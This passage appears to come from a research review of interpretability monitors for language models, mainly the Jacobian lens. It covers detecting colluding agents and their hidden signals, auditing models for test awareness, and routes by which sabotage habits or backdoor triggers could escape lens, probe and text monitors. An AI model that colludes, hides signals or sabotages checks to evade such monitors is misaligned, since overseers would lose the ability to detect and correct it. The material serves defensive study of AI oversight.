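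A monitor based on these words would raise many false alarms. If one agent in a hundred were colluding, only 2.6% of the alarms would be correct. Words for remorse were more specific, appearing for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents. At the same rate of collusion, about 15% of alarms based on them would be correct. The colluders' prompts contained the instructions to collude, so some of the readings may reflect the prompt. The test doesn't show that the lens would catch agents that came up with the plan themselves.

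A card game gave clearer evidence that the agents use what the lens finds. One agent used innocent-sounding remarks to tell another whether the card count was negative, neutral or "hot". The researchers swapped the lens directions for "hot" and "negative" in the receiver's hidden states, at every token except the last. Before the swap, the receiver read 2% of negative hands as hot. An exact swap raised this to 30%, and a swap 1.25 times as strong raised it to 57%. Swapping the directions for random pairs of words had no such effect.

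They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples and no list of suspicious words. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. Let z be the share of an agent's readout that a concept takes up. For each pair of agents i and j, the detector computes

g(i, j) = √(z(i) · z(j))

It then subtracts the average of g between the pair and the other agents. If a concept makes up 9% of the readout for each of two agents and 1% for each of the others, g is 0.09 within the pair and 0.03 between the pair and an outsider, so the difference is 0.06. The detector averages such differences over concepts, layers and turns. Its AUROCs, averaged over four models, were:

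| Scenarios | Detector without labels | Supervised probes |
|---|---|---|
| Main set | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Card game | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.519 | 0.729 |

The detector did well when the honest agents had similar jobs but failed when their jobs differed, because honest pairs then also share concepts that the others lack. This is a serious limitation, since agents in real deployments will often have different roles. Molinari and Bettineschi suggest using the detector alongside probes, for cases where nobody has labelled examples.

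### A tool for leads, not verdicts

Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to help auditors more with generating hypotheses about why a model did something odd than with confirming them. Nanda thinks the lens will miss important things and produce many false positives, like essentially every other interpretability technique. If the lens indicated during a known test that a model was aware of being tested but hadn't said so, Nanda would become moderately more confident that the model was aware.

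An automated audit by Gurnee and colleagues supports this view. An agent used readouts to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. On four transcripts, it did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with a natural language autoencoder. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10 with the lens, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the autoencoder. In one of these, the lens returned no Russian-specific words before "vodka", although the autoencoder's explanations had described the user as Russian. The comparison favours the autoencoder because the accepted answers came from the paper that introduced it.

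The lens needs much less computation than the autoencoder. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so explaining every token in a transcript would take roughly 500 times as much computation as running the model on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors could sensibly use the lens to scan whole transcripts, the autoencoder to examine suspicious passages, and other evidence to check what both tools find.

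### How dangerous computation could escape

Even a well-run audit of this kind might miss something dangerous. The argument that it could has four premises:

- Models can compute something consequential without writing it down.
- Some of this computation never takes a form that a lens or decoder can put into words.
- Harmful behaviour could rely on computation of that kind.
- No other monitor would catch it.

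There is good evidence that models can do consequential computation without writing it down. The blackmail readouts appeared before the model had written a word, and the models described in the previous section complete substantial tasks without written reasoning. Writing still helps with longer reasoning, because a model can perform only a limited number of steps in one pass through its layers. But as models learn to do more in a single pass, their text becomes a less reliable guide to their computation.

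Gurnee and colleagues tested how much a model can do without word-aligned content. At each token of Claude Sonnet 4.5, across a range of layers, they removed the hidden state's component along each of the ten most active lens directions. They kept the components for words the model was likely to say next, so the test would affect its internal reasoning more than its choice of words. They then compared scores on 14 tasks.

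Even the heaviest version had little effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar or extracting an answer from a passage, but it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Performance on translation, analogies, summaries and poetry fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Text and lens monitors may therefore partly compensate for each other, since the model relied less on word-aligned content when it wrote out its reasoning.

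The tasks the model could still do show that useful computation can continue without the directions the lens ranks as most active, but that computation may still be expressible in words. The model may have used concepts that span several tokens, which could be identified with the template lens but not with the Jacobian lens. Leaving likely next words in place may also have protected classification, where the conclusion and the answer are often the same word.

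Gurnee and colleagues suggest that training could make a harmful behaviour as automatic as breaking lines at the right width. For example, a coding agent might learn to weaken a certain type of security check whenever it encounters one. It would not have to represent "sabotage" or weigh the risk of detection, so an audit might find nothing alarming.

A plan for an unfamiliar situation would be harder to hide, because the model has to combine facts in new ways, and the experiments suggest that word-aligned content is important for this. On 90 two-step questions, the researchers swapped one intermediate concept for another, using directions they had found without the lens. Swapping only the word-aligned part changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials, although this part held only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping only the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers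 also kept the word-aligned part of the state at its original values.

Evidence about habits is more mixed. Both misaligned models had practised their behaviour and still produced revealing words, but both had also read documents that described it. Another experiment instilled a good disposition instead. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. The model also became more honest when nobody interrupted it, and the lens returned more words such as "ethical" and "truth". They then removed the directions for these words. The scores below run from 0 for honest to 1 for dishonest:

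| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an invented software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Following a deceptive instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, nearly all of the improvement depended on the words the researchers removed. In the second, the trained model remained much more honest than the original even without those words. A disposition can therefore influence behaviour through directions that an auditor's word list doesn't cover, even when the training was in words. A disposition learned purely from rewards might leave fewer traces in words. Training against a monitor can also weaken the monitor. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises this concern about decoded hidden states.

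The weakest premise is that no other monitor would catch the behaviour. A linear probe can detect content that has no name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour) that other methods can detect even though the model might be unable to describe it. A text monitor can also catch the behaviour from its effects, such as a weakened security check in the code. To escape all three, a habit would have to leave no recognisable words in the readout, fall outside what the probes were built to detect, and produce actions that look normal. This is possible, particularly for subtle sabotage, but no study described here has demonstrated it.

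Gurnee and colleagues' experiments support treating a suspicious readout from the lens as a reason to investigate and a clean one as weak evidence of safety. The researchers don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring.

### Whether the unreadable early layers matter

Most of these audits leave out roughly the first third of the network. The collusion detector averages over every layer its lens covers, so its scores don't show what any early layers contribute. Donnelly and colleagues also gave activation oracles states from 25% of depth, but none of their methods was reliable. In a standard transformer, early layers can affect the output only through later ones, so the hidden states at 40% of depth, across all token positions, determine everything the model computes after that point. A monitor that could fully interpret those states would not need to read the earlier ones.

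The delay would rarely matter either. A model usually has to write many tokens to take an action such as running a command, and it runs all its layers for each one. Software can hold the command until a monitor has read the middle layers.

The lens can show an overseer the result of a step without showing the step itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate value 21 but little sign of the addition. Swapping the directions for 4 or 17 in the upper half of the network had almost no effect, perhaps because the model had already added them or because it did so outside the word directions. Swapping 21 for 63, however, substantially raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.

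However, a readable layer can still carry content in an unreadable form. Suppose the early layers detect a secret trigger and mark it along a direction that doesn't correspond to any word. The middle layers might carry this mark forward unchanged, and the late layers might turn it directly into harmful output. A lens would show nothing unusual until the harmful words were about to appear. In that case, the early layers might be the easiest place to learn what the trigger is.

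Researchers could test this by training models to perform a harmful habit using rewards alone, without documents or instructions that describe it, and reading every layer as the habit becomes more practised. If the warning words faded from the middle layers while the behaviour continued, word-based monitors could miss well-practised habits. If probes could still detect the habit in those layers, the problem would be the reading method rather than the depth of the layers.

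Researchers could test the route more directly by adding or removing the trigger in the early layers while holding the word-aligned part of the middle layers at its original values, as Gurnee and colleagues did for two-step questions. If the harmful behaviour still changed, the trigger's effect would be travelling through content that the lens can't read. If the behaviour stayed the same, the effect would be travelling through the readable part of the middle layers, where a monitor might catch it.
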